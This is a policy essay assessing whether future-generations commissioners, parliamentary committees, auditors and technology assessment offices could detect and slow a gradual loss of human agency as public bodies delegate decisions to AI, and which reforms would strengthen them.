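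In an essay for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, the political scientist Graham Smith defends independent oversight as a democratic function in its own right. Democracies already rely on unelected judges and auditors to check the people in power. Smith thinks an office for future generations is more legitimate if citizens, and not only scientists or lawyers, take a real part in its work and governance. Fülöp likewise trusted local communities to know their own environmental problems. Public involvement makes an office more accountable to living people, but not to those yet to be born. Residents may, for example, want cheap electricity now and be content to leave the waste to someone else.

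Another difficulty is that nobody can ask people in 2100 what they want, and those who think carefully about it disagree. The British commission opposed new nuclear power by only eight votes to seven, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Future generations would benefit from both a stable climate and not inheriting nuclear waste, and the commissioners could not agree on which mattered more.

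One reply is to stick to needs that hardly anyone doubts. New Zealand's commissioner argued in 2002 that although future tastes may be hard to predict, people will certainly need food, clean water and energy. Another reply, which Shoham favoured, is to protect choices instead of guessing how people will use them. Krajnyák cites the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, whose first principle of fairness between generations is to conserve options. Dennis Thompson's chapter in González-Ricoy and Gosseries's collection proposes trustees to protect the democratic process itself.

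These replies suit human agency better than most other subjects. An overseer would need to know whether people in 2060 could still decide against having AI systems draft their laws, for instance because enough officials could do the work without AI, but not whether they will want to. Keeping that option open costs money now, and voters may reasonably disagree about how much to pay. Experts can tell voters what they stand to lose, but have no special authority to decide what it is worth.

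Later voters should be able to abolish an overseer, because they might have good reasons to replace it. The French constitution of 1793, which the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* quotes, declared that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. This is a good argument against irreversible decisions, whether about nuclear waste or AI, and also against making an overseer impossible to abolish.

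## Could any of these bodies notice and slow a loss of human influence to AI?

An overseer that survives is of little use unless it can also notice a slow change and get somebody to respond to it. The grades below for the four kinds of body use the definitions of "yes", "partly" and "no" given with the five tests.

| Test | Wales's Commissioner | Finland's committee | GAO | Europe's assessment offices |
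|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is its remit wide enough? | Partly: any subject, but only Welsh public bodies | Yes | Yes, though requests from Congress come first | Partly: most need a request |
| Can it get the information? | Partly: from public bodies, in a section 20 review | Partly: ministries report to parliament | Partly: from federal agencies | No: they rely on what others volunteer |
| Has it the expertise? | Partly: knows public bodies, borrows knowledge of AI | Partly: a few clerks and commissioned studies | Yes | Partly: small staffs and outside experts |
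| Can it make others act? | Partly: bodies must respond to a review | Partly: ministers must answer demands that parliament adopts | Partly: for audits, but not for assessments | No |
| Can it survive a hostile government? | Partly: a law protects it, but ministers set its budget | Partly: parliament could abolish it by changing its own rules | Partly: Congress can cut its budget | Partly at best: Denmark and Flanders stopped funding theirs |

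GAO has the best grades and the European offices have the worst. But adding up the grades would be misleading, because one failure can cancel several strengths. For example, an office can't use its expertise if it can't get the information it needs.

None of the four can make an AI company hand over information, and none can block or delay a decision, so a country that copied all of them would still lack both powers. These bodies could probably notice people losing influence inside government, if they chose to look, but would struggle to notice it in companies. To slow the loss, they would have to persuade others to act.

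### Good outcomes that nobody controls

Wales's seven goals describe how people should live, with little about who should decide. If AI-run services made Wales healthier, more prosperous and more equal, residents and councillors could have less and less say without anyone breaking the law, and public bodies could still truthfully report progress on most of the goals.

Even the goal of a vibrant culture has this weakness. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Someone counting artworks and audiences would think these cultures were doing well.

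A Commissioner could answer that the Act also protects future generations' ability to meet their needs, and that people cannot be sure of meeting their needs if they are unable to change course. This reading is reasonable, but no Commissioner has used it in a review of AI. A council could reply that its software meets residents' needs better than its staff did.

One of Wales's 50 national indicators comes closer to human agency because it covers whether people feel able to influence decisions affecting their local area. If the figure fell faster in areas where councils had adopted AI, the Commissioner would have a good reason to investigate. But the indicator measures feelings, and an applicant who gets a quick, polite letter from an AI system may feel better heard than one who waited months for an official. Both may be unaware of who or what made the decision. The figure could also fall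 because of budget cuts unrelated to AI. From the figure alone, the Commissioner could not tell which decisions people had lost influence over, or whether they could get it back.

The Act also does not bind the UK government department that pays most welfare benefits in Wales. If that department let AI decide claims, the Commissioner could comment but not open a review.

Most European assessment offices can study almost any technology, but they usually need a request first. In Germany, a party that had promised to save money with AI could block a study of the consequences. The Dutch institute sets its own agenda. Finland's committee does too, which is why its remit gets a clear "yes".

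### What companies disclose

For information from outside government, all four kinds of body depend largely on what companies choose to publish, and companies publish almost nothing on this subject. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any statement recognising one of 24 risks from AI. The sample comprised the top 100 companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control.

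Four of the top 100 companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged this risk, and none of the other 100 did. This gives an estimate of 0.4% for the largest 1,000 companies. None of the top 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power among those who own it.

A company may manage a risk without discussing it in public, or discuss it without doing anything. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. But an overseer would need more detail than even the companies that reported something usually gave. Of the top 100, 71 described some action against AI risks, but the researchers could rarely tell which risk it was meant to reduce. An overseer could not learn from such documents how many lending or hiring decisions a bank had delegated to AI.

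Better disclosure might have some effect even if the overseer could not give orders. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies later cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Delegation to AI would be harder to report than tonnes of carbon dioxide, because firms could disagree about what counts as a decision and who made it.

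### An invented example: a council's housing decisions

In an invented example, a council makes 10,000 housing decisions a year. In year one, an AI system drafts 20% of the decisions, and officers overturn 12% of its drafts. By year five, it drafts 95%, and officers overturn 1% of its drafts.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the AI drafts | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| Drafts that officers overturn | 240 | 95 |
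| Decisions that officers make without a draft | 8,000 | 500 |

The AI now drafts almost five times as many decisions, but officers overturn fewer than half as many drafts as they did at first. The council might cite this as proof that the system works, and it might be right. If only 1% of the drafts in year five are faulty, the officers catch all 95 of them.

But suppose 12% of the drafts are still faulty. There would be 1,140 faulty drafts in year five, and officers who overturned 95 would let 1,045 through. They might have less time for each case, or have come to trust a system that is usually right. They would also be out of practice. If the council still had 20 officers, each would make 25 unaided decisions a year, down from 400. The overturn rate is 1% either way, so nobody could tell from it whether the drafts had improved or scrutiny had weakened.

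The council could find out by picking 400 drafted cases at random and having experienced officers decide them without seeing the drafts. The officers should disagree with about 48 of the drafts if 12% were faulty, and with about four if 1% were. Officers sometimes disagree with one another, so a second group would have to decide the same cases for comparison. At 15 minutes a case, each group would need 100 hours.

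People could lose agency even if the drafts were perfect. The council might be unable to change its housing policy without the supplier's help, or to do the work itself if the supplier doubled the price. Applicants who were refused might find that no official could explain why.

If the council were Welsh, the Commissioner would probably see nothing unusual in year one. The council would not have to count AI drafts in its annual report, which by year five might mention shorter waiting times. He could open a section 20 review at any point and recommend the test with 400 cases, and the council would have to respond. But reviews are so rare that he would be unlikely to review this council before somebody complained.

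Finland's committee would be unlikely to come across one council's figures unless an expert mentioned them at a hearing. It could more usefully get parliament to demand that the government collect overturn rates from every council. Ministers would have to report on their response, but they could answer a loosely worded demand with new guidelines. If parliament adopted the demand towards the end of its term, the first national figures might not arrive before year four or five.

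GAO audits the federal government, so a closer American case would be a federal agency that used AI to draft decisions on benefits. If a committee asked for an audit in year one, GAO might report in year two or three, when the overturn rate would already be falling. It could recommend the same test and later check whether the agency had run it. Of the four bodies, GAO has the best chance of seeing the trend early, but only if somebody outside GAO or on its staff thinks to ask the right question.

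A European assessment office might receive a request in year one and publish its report in year three. The report would rely on councils that had agreed to talk, and few councils with something to hide would probably do so. It could explain very well why a falling overturn rate is ambiguous. The office would then offer parliament some options and move on to another subject, two years before the figures in the table became striking.

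### Too early to know, too late to change

The housing example is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

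In year one, the council could drop its AI system within weeks, because officers still make 8,000 decisions without it. But nothing has gone wrong yet, so anyone who objected would be guessing. By year five there is something to investigate, but many officers may have left and the council has already spent the savings.

Technology assessment is an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning about effects sooner. OTA learned about the effects of electronic monitoring at work early enough, but Congress did not act. Foresight therefore deals with only half of the dilemma, because it does not ensure that anyone acts on what is learned.

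Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects well enough, and wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. This advice suits an overseer of human agency. Each year it could ask how long the council would need to take the work back, what this would cost, and how many of the council's staff could still do it. It would not have to predict what AI will do to housing policy in 2040. If the time needed rose from three weeks to two years, that would be a warning even if every tenant was satisfied.

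### A two-year study and a 3.6-month doubling

The dilemma gets worse when technology changes quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks.

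If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times during a two-year assessment. Models at the end of the study could then complete tasks roughly a hundred times as long as models could at the start. TAB's full assessments approved in June 2026 are due within 18 months, which is five doublings, or a factor of 32. A two-page GAO Spotlight takes three months, less than one doubling time.

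This calculation illustrates a mismatch and is not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the rate. In their company study, Saeri and colleagues cite a longer-run average of one doubling every seven months since 2019, which would bring an elevenfold increase in two years. Over Finland's four-year cycle of reports on the future, the faster rate would give a factor of about 10,000, which is not a sound basis for planning.

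Organisations also adopt AI much more slowly than AI improves. US Census Bureau figures in the same study put AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees at 33% in January 2026 and 42% in August. If use kept rising at that pace, a two-year study begun in January would come out when about 64% of them used AI. Missing that change would be serious, but a public body could track it with an annual count.

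So these bodies would do better to count the tasks people have delegated to AI than to describe what AI can do. Such descriptions go out of date quickly, as parts of Austria's brief on AI agents did. A count of how many housing decisions AI drafted in 2025 would still be correct in 2035, and it would be more useful by then because it could be compared with ten later figures.

### Who should act on a warning?

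An overseer without power over companies or ministers needs someone else to accept responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

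Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, and 127 of them listed loss of human agency and autonomy among their areas of expertise. The definition of that risk, also used in the study of companies, includes personal effects such as feeling disempowered or thinking less well, so it is broader than human agency as used here.

The experts did not place loss of human agency among the five most severe risks, or among the five they most often chose as a top concern. Power centralisation, which overlaps with it, was on both lists. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

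These percentages are opinions, and specialists in a risk tend to give higher figures than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The ranking, however, may understate the risk to human agency. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts can picture a catastrophe from weapons more easily than one from gradual social change. A five-year horizon also leaves little time for a slow loss to become catastrophic. One expert expected this risk to be "highly neglected" over those five years, even though most of the chances to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within them.

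The panel was clearer about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, experts assigned most of it to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. They disagreed somewhat in their written comments on human agency. One expert gave developers the highest responsibility rating because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. Another held users mainly responsible, since they decide what to hand over. The housing example partly supports both views, because the supplier designed the system and the council chose to rely on it.

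The study defines governance actors as those who create or enforce laws, regulations, standards or guidelines. Most of the bodies in the table don't create or enforce any of these, so they could at best pass a warning to the people whom the experts hold responsible. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share a responsibility that nobody takes it. An overseer might make this less likely by publicly naming the minister or company that could act on each warning. Finland's parliament did not do this in its demand about AI.

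### Are these bodies too weak to matter?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that oversight boards would keep real control even if they survived. People can question an official and hold them to account, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for anyone to review properly. Politicians might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If a committee then summoned a minister, it would hear an AI system's account of work done by other AI systems.

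*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how an overseer might lose its ability to do long-term work well before that point. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow ones, and each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work. An economist who could have spotted a slow danger keeps getting emergency assignments and eventually leaves. After enough crises, nobody is left who could rebuild the work. The paper calls this a "capacity cascade".

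The paper also includes a simulation in which, without safeguards, people's ability to contest decisions declines past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Combining ways to challenge decisions with guaranteed attention to the most important problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it. These dates depend on the assumptions of a simplified model, so they can't be used to predict how long a real institution would last.

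The mechanism is more believable, since staff shortages already limit the Welsh office's work on AI. But Finland's committee has kept up its long-term work through a financial crisis and a pandemic with only a handful of staff. It does not examine bills, so ministers have little reason to borrow its clerks in an emergency.

The best argument for using these bodies is that they already have legal powers, access and cross-party support that a new watchdog would need years to acquire. A Welsh council cannot refuse to take part in a section 20 review. Finland's committee can question both academics and the prime minister. A TAB report reaches the Bundestag with the consent of every parliamentary group. Creating a new body can take years, as in Hungary, where eight years passed between the first draft law for an ombudsman and the election of the first one.

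Both sides may be right about different periods. The doubts that Kulveit and colleagues raise apply mainly once AI does most of the governing. Today an official who reads a critical report can still change a procedure, cancel a contract or hire somebody. Advice works only while officials can act on it, so a weak overseer would have more influence now than after another decade of delegation to AI.

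### Using AI to watch AI

An overseer with few staff will be tempted to use AI, and researchers in this field already do. For the study of companies' disclosures, Saeri and colleagues used a language model to screen 13,999 search results. A person then read in full the documents the model marked to keep, but only scanned those it marked to reject. In the Delphi study, experts received AI-written summaries of one another's comments, with the original comments underneath. Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude and the latest Finnish study of radical technologies also depended on automated tools.

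The researchers were careful to check the results, and without AI they could not have studied nearly as much. But as in the housing example, people were checking selections made by software. If the language model tended to overlook companies that discussed human agency in unusual terms, a person skimming thousands of rejected results might overlook them too.

If a public overseer used the same AI model as the council it was reviewing, both might make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. The overseer might also be buying the model from a company it ought to criticise. And it could come under pressure to use more AI every year, because public bodies can now produce long, fluent replies to its questions with almost no effort.

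Doing this work without AI would take a lot of staff time. One person working full-time would need well over a year to read all 9,500 of the imaginary council's drafted decisions at 15 minutes each, and Wales has 22 councils. As a better compromise, the overseer could use AI to search widely for signs of trouble and have its own staff judge a random sample of a few hundred decisions by hand, without seeing the AI's results.

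The overseer should also publish how often its staff overrule their AI tools. If that rate fell from 12% to 1% in five years, the overseer would have to work out whether the tools had improved or the staff had stopped checking.

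## Which reforms would make such a body stronger?

Even an overseer that checks its AI tools carefully will achieve little if ministers can cut its budget, ignore its advice or refuse it information. Most of the remedies for these weaknesses have been tried somewhere, which gives some idea of what adopting them would involve.

### Independence

Such a body would be stronger if parliament, rather than ministers, appointed and funded its head. A minister who disliked a report could not then choose a milder successor or cut the next budget. New Zealand's parliament funds its environment commissioner, and the Senedd committee wants ministers to consider something similar for Wales. In Scotland, a bill for a future generations commissioner would have had the King appoint parliament's nominee, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland)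 Bill* (2025). But a parliament that funds watchdogs also has reasons to save money. In September 2025, while the bill was still in committee, the Scottish Parliament agreed that it should not support any new "advocacy-type" bodies.

A budget fixed for several years would let an overseer promise the same count every year and hire specialists to carry it out. Germany's TAB comes close, since the Bundestag engages the Karlsruhe institute for five years at a time. But parliament could not easily move the money elsewhere in a recession or if the office did poor work. A sum fixed in cash would also lose nearly a fifth of its value over seven years if prices rose by 3% a year.

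Constitutional protection is the only one of these reforms that would stop an ordinary majority from abolishing the body. Hungary's constitution establishes the ombudsman's office that includes the deputy for future generations. However, Orbán's two-thirds majority replaced the previous constitution, so this protection doesn't hold against a majority large enough to change the constitution. Italy amended its constitution in 2022 to include fairness between generations, but that principle does not itself provide staff or a budget for a body to uphold it.

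The main drawback of entrenching such a body is that it weakens democratic control. Gregory and Maheshwari, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, object that voters must be able to undo what earlier voters did, and that entrenched institutions prevent this. The objection is awkward for an overseer of human agency, whose purpose is to keep decisions reversible. One compromise would be to require two parliamentary votes to abolish the body, one before an election and one after it. A government could then not close the body in anger, but voters would keep the final say.

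### Force

A duty to reply by a deadline is the mildest way to give advice more force. Finnish ministers must report every year on what they have done about parliament's demands, and the Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* contained a section headed "Requirement to respond". The main burden is staff time, but there is also a risk of empty replies. Welsh ministers, for instance, marked some recommendations as "adopted" because of things they had already done. A stricter law could require each reply to name a minister, an action and a date, or to give reasons for refusing.

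Legal standing would let the overseer bring cases that residents cannot afford. Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights can go to the Constitutional Court, and the Senedd committee suggested that Wales consider legal challenges by its Commissioner. Lawyers from the UK Environmental Law Association told the Scottish Parliament's committee that applicants in such cases must show a sufficient interest and a real prospect of success, and that most challenges still fail. As in Wales, the public body only has to show that it considered the matter.

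The right to sue would be much more useful if the law also set a standard that a judge could test. For example, the law might require a council to be able to take back any delegated decision within six months. Both sides would have to pay lawyers' fees, and judges would have a larger role in public policy. David Bell, an economics professor, warned the Scottish committee that enforceable rights would make the bill substantially more expensive.

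A power to delay, which Israel's commissioner had in practice, is stronger still, but it is also the power most likely to cause resentment. A short pause, available only before a step that is hard to reverse, might cause less. For example, an overseer could delay a council's plan to dismiss the last officers able to decide housing cases without AI. The council could go ahead after 60 days if it had published its reasons.

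### Access to records

A right to demand records would let an overseer get figures such as how often staff overturn AI drafts. Israel's commissioner had such a right, and the Scottish commissioner could have required witnesses and documents in an investigation. But the right is useless if nobody keeps the records, so the law would also have to require public bodies to record their use of AI.

Suppliers are harder to reach. Carnegie UK, a charity that works on wellbeing policy, wanted the Scottish duty to cover private companies doing government work. Scotland's International Development Alliance, a network of aid and development organisations, wanted companies that failed to meet the duty temporarily barred from public contracts. The same method would work for records of AI use. A council's contract could require the supplier to keep a log of drafts and changes to the system and give it to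 the overseer on request.

Suppliers would probably charge more for this and try to protect trade secrets. The Scottish minister Richard Lochhead also complained that investigations would take up public bodies' time and money, and that nobody knew how many there would be. The overseer would still see only what companies do for the state, so a bank could keep its lending decisions private. But this reform would make the most difference to the existing bodies, because a reply by a deadline, a court case or a pause is of little use to an overseer that does not know what has happened.

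### What reformers are trying now

Several current attempts would strengthen bodies for the long term or create new ones. None of them is mainly about AI.

| Attempt | Status in late 2026 | Is AI or human agency in its remit? |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh Committee for the Future | Proposed in May, but not among the committees the Senedd approved in June | "Technological disruption" is; neither AI nor human agency by name |
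| Similar committees elsewhere | Spreading | AI is a subject in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya |
| Scottish commissioner | Parliament rejected the bill in January | Neither by name, though "wellbeing" could cover both |
| EU commissioner for intergenerational fairness | In office, with a non-binding strategy | Neither is one of the strategy's three pillars |
| UN special envoy for future generations | On hold | Neither is among the envoy's three tasks |

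*A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, describes a committee that would examine bills, spending and policy for their long-term effects, and question the First Minister. The Commissioner could be its main adviser, as the Auditor General is for the committee on public accounts. Unlike Finland's committee, it would directly influence the law, but it might take over tasks from three existing committees and so turn them into rivals.

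The Commissioner also suggests the chair could rotate among the heads of other committees every six or twelve months. That would connect the committee to the rest of the Senedd, but such short terms seem poorly suited to tracking a change that takes ten years. The Senedd (2026) approved 13 committees in June, one more than before, and gave none of them this job.

Interest abroad is growing. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 26 countries attended the first world summit of committees for the future, in Finland in 2022, and more than 70 parliaments took part in the 2025 summit in Chile. Attending a summit commits a parliament to nothing, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of institutions. Some parliaments have gone further. Lithuania's has worked on scenarios for 2050, and New Zealand's examines the long-term briefings that government departments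 write.

Scotland had the most detailed recent debate. In March 2025, Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill that would have required public bodies to have "due regard" to wellbeing and sustainable development. It would also have allowed a commissioner to investigate whether they did. Of the 41 people and organisations that answered the committee's question about a commissioner, 28 were in favour. Some respondents gave the growing use of AI as one reason to think further ahead.

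The Scottish government had consulted on its own bill in 2023. It dropped that bill and then opposed Boyack's, according to North Edinburgh News's *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*. Ministers preferred to reform the National Performance Framework, Scotland's existing set of national goals. Parliament rejected Boyack's bill on 22 January 2026, according to the timeline in Scotland's International Development Alliance's *Wellbeing & sustainable development*.

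In 2024 the European Union gave Glenn Micallef a new portfolio for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. Unlike the Welsh Commissioner, he belongs to the executive, the European Commission, so he is poorly placed to criticise it. The Commission adopted a strategy in March 2026. Its three pillars are fair policymaking, fair opportunities, and fair places to live (Tilbury, 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). The Commission will check major proposals for their effect on young people and build an index of inequality between generations. The index could show that young people earn less than their parents did, but it would not measure how much they decide for themselves.

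Euronews's *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) calls the strategy a "non-binding document". The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigned for the new portfolio, thought the strategy relied on dialogue and good practice where it needed enforceable measures. *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations* (Singh, 2026) mentions AI, but as a worry about future jobs.

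World leaders at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 and took note of a plan for a special envoy. According to Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, the UN's budget committee declined to pay for the post in June 2025. Officials had written the envoy's terms of reference by July, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Tilbury contrasts this with the EU, which had a named commissioner and a strategy within eighteen months.

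Private donors could fund a UN envoy for future generations, as the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* proposes. The envoy would help states apply the UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which governments will review in 2028. The envoy would also promote the declaration inside the UN and connect it with other global issues, which could easily include AI. But if the donors had made their money from AI, an envoy who warned about it would face the same conflict of interest as an office that depends on a minister.

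### John and MacAskill's proposals

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill offer a more ambitious programme in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. As longtermists, they hold that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They blame short-term politics on poor information, weak motivation and bad incentives, and propose four institutions to counter these problems.

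John and MacAskill propose research institutes inside government that would report regularly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. The institutes would choose their own subjects, and professional associations might choose the researchers so that politicians could not. Legislators might be required to read the reports and reply. John and MacAskill cite the Office of Technology Assessment as a precedent. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports from "useful" to "very useful". Congress closed the office five years later, so producing useful reports is not enough to protect such a body.

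Futures assemblies would be permanent bodies of 50 to 250 citizens, drawn by lot, who advise the government on behalf of later generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, without having to win elections or please donors. John and MacAskill wrote that no government had tried this, but the German-speaking region of Belgium has a similar body, a permanent council of 24 randomly chosen citizens. The council picks subjects for citizens' assemblies and follows up their recommendations with politicians, but it isn't charged with speaking for future people.

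An assembly could help decide which tasks people want to keep for themselves, as the Danish conferences might have done. But its members would be living people, and only their instructions would direct them to put later generations first. It would also be expensive. Paying a hundred members £60,000 each would cost £6 million a year, almost four times the budget of Wales's Commissioner, and that excludes advisers.

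Posterity impact statements would extend the idea of environmental impact statements. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish an assessment of those effects. If the assessment predicted harm, the penalty might be embarrassment, or legislators might have to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. A British bill introduced by Lord Bird would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, and Italy now requires assessments of how new laws affect different generations.

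Opponents of a project could use such statements to delay it for short-term reasons, and nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until then. Officials may also fill in the form without asking who may overrule an AI system. The impact assessment for the Welsh AI plan covered long-term thinking and prevention but left out this important question. A better form for human agency would have officials explain how a public body could take the decision back, and an auditor could check their answer straight away.

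The fourth proposal is a second chamber of parliament for future generations. Both chambers would have to pass every law. Members would again be chosen by lottery, with some places for experts, and would work towards measurable long-term targets. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions according to how well things had turned out. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any country has today.

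If the targets were for things like health and income, the chamber might hand more and more decisions to AI to meet them. Members would also have to trust that whoever sets their pensions in 40 years shares their idea of success.

John and MacAskill recommend starting with the three advisory reforms because governments are less likely to repeal them. They cite Israel and Hungary, which soon lost bodies that, by their account, had vetoes or similarly decisive powers. Hungary is a weak example because its government merged the whole ombudsman system.

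Gregory and Maheshwari think the programme cannot stay democratic. They argue that to protect the distant future, institutions would need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, resist public pressure and put future people's interests first. Each of these requirements replaces something that makes a government answerable to its voters. They accept that democracies can and do plan beyond the next election, so their argument isn't aimed at a modest office that looks 20 years ahead. It also has less force against assemblies and research institutes that only give advice.

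Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, find the conflict less clear. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, future people may have a claim to be represented. They also discuss the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments do not rule future people, because future people can repeal the laws they inherit. This is reassuring only as long as future people are able to repeal those laws. A society that could no longer run its courts or ministries without AI might keep the legal right to change course but lack the means to do it.

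### One office or shared work?

A country that wanted someone to watch over human agency could create a single office, with parliament appointing its head and the powers to demand records, require replies and impose short delays. Or it could divide the work among bodies that many countries already have. The second design might run on a yearly cycle:

1. An assessment office works out what to measure and studies what AI is doing in companies and culture as well as government.
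2. The national auditor collects the same figures from every public body and tests a sample.
3. A parliamentary committee questions the ministers responsible and sets a date for their replies.

In the invented example of the council's housing decisions, the auditor would notice the falling overturn rate and arrange the 400-case test. The assessment office could explain the result to the committee, which could question the housing minister about it.

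The grades below assume that both designs have the right to see suppliers' records, and use the same definitions as before.

| Test | One new office | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Is its remit wide enough? | Yes, if the law says so | Yes, if the assessment office can choose its own subjects |
| Can it get the information? | Partly: from public bodies and their suppliers | Partly: the same |
| Has it the expertise? | Partly: it would have to build a staff from nothing | Yes with a strong team like GAO's, otherwise partly |
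| Can it make others act? | Yes, through its power to delay | Partly: ministers must reply but may refuse |
| Can it survive a hostile government? | Partly, unless the constitution protects it | Partly, but a government would have to weaken several bodies |

Neither design passes every test. The new office would have more power, but it would need years to learn the work and would give a hostile government a single target. Sharing the work is safer, mainly because parliament needs its auditor for other reasons, but each body may assume another is dealing with the problem. Requiring the committee to publish one joint report a year would reduce this risk, since its members would have to explain any gap.

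In *Putting collective wellbeing and sustainable development into action*, French and Wallace (2024) compared similar options for Scotland. Their six models included a commissioner, a larger role for the auditor, and representation in parliament. According to the Scottish Parliament committee's summary of the paper, they expected a commissioner to have the greatest impact and cost the most, but thought a lasting solution would combine several models. They estimated that the auditor's extra work would cost £200,000 to £250,000 a year.

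Audit Scotland, which supports the country's Auditor General, replied that the estimate was not its own and that new duties might dilute its existing audits. French and Wallace also warned that an auditor who advises a public body may later have to judge the result. Scotland's Children and Young People's Commissioner opposed a new commissioner but thought the audit option was probably the most effective.

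Shared work looks like the better way to begin overseeing human agency. The auditor's figures would be useful even if parliament later created a separate office, because that office could start with several years of evidence.

### The case that neither is worth its cost

The Scottish Parliament now expects any new body it supports to be a last resort, to fill a clear gap and to deal with a permanent problem. The committee that examined Boyack's bill concluded that other options remained and that the commissioner's work would overlap with existing bodies' work. An earlier committee complained that politicians sometimes see a new commissioner as "a quick win" when a public service is failing. An overseer of human agency could also be criticised for overlap, since ombudsmen, auditors and data protection regulators already deal with parts of the problem.

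Overseeing human agency also raises particular doubts. Nobody has shown how large the loss of agency is, and there is no agreed way to distinguish it from helpful delegation. A national body might lack power over the companies that develop AI. A watchdog that found nothing wrong every year could do harm by persuading people that somebody was dealing with the problem.

Governments might protect human agency better by spending a commissioner's budget on it directly. The £1.6 million a year that pays for Wales's Commissioner would employ 32 housing officers at £50,000 each, who could continue to decide cases without AI. Bell made a related point about the Scottish bill, suggesting that the government could help future generations by moving money from day-to-day spending into investment.

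Defenders of such offices reply that they cost little compared with the spending they influence. In a written answer to the Senedd, *WQ98173 (e) Tabled on 03/03/2026* (2026), a Welsh minister said the Commissioner's work was a leading factor behind a 2023 legal duty on socially responsible procurement. If that is right, one review helped change how public bodies spend billions of pounds. But this is the government's own assessment of an office it funds, and one success with procurement is weak evidence that an overseer could slow the delegation of decisions to AI.

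Cost is a strong objection to a new office with wide powers, which would have little evidence to act on at first, but a weaker one to a yearly check by an existing auditor. Testing 400 housing cases in each of Wales's 22 councils, with two groups of officers, would take 4,400 hours a year, which is the work of fewer than three full-time staff. At £50,000 each, they would cost about £140,000 a year for one service. If after five years the results showed that officers still caught bad drafts and could still do the work themselves, parliament could stop paying for the test.
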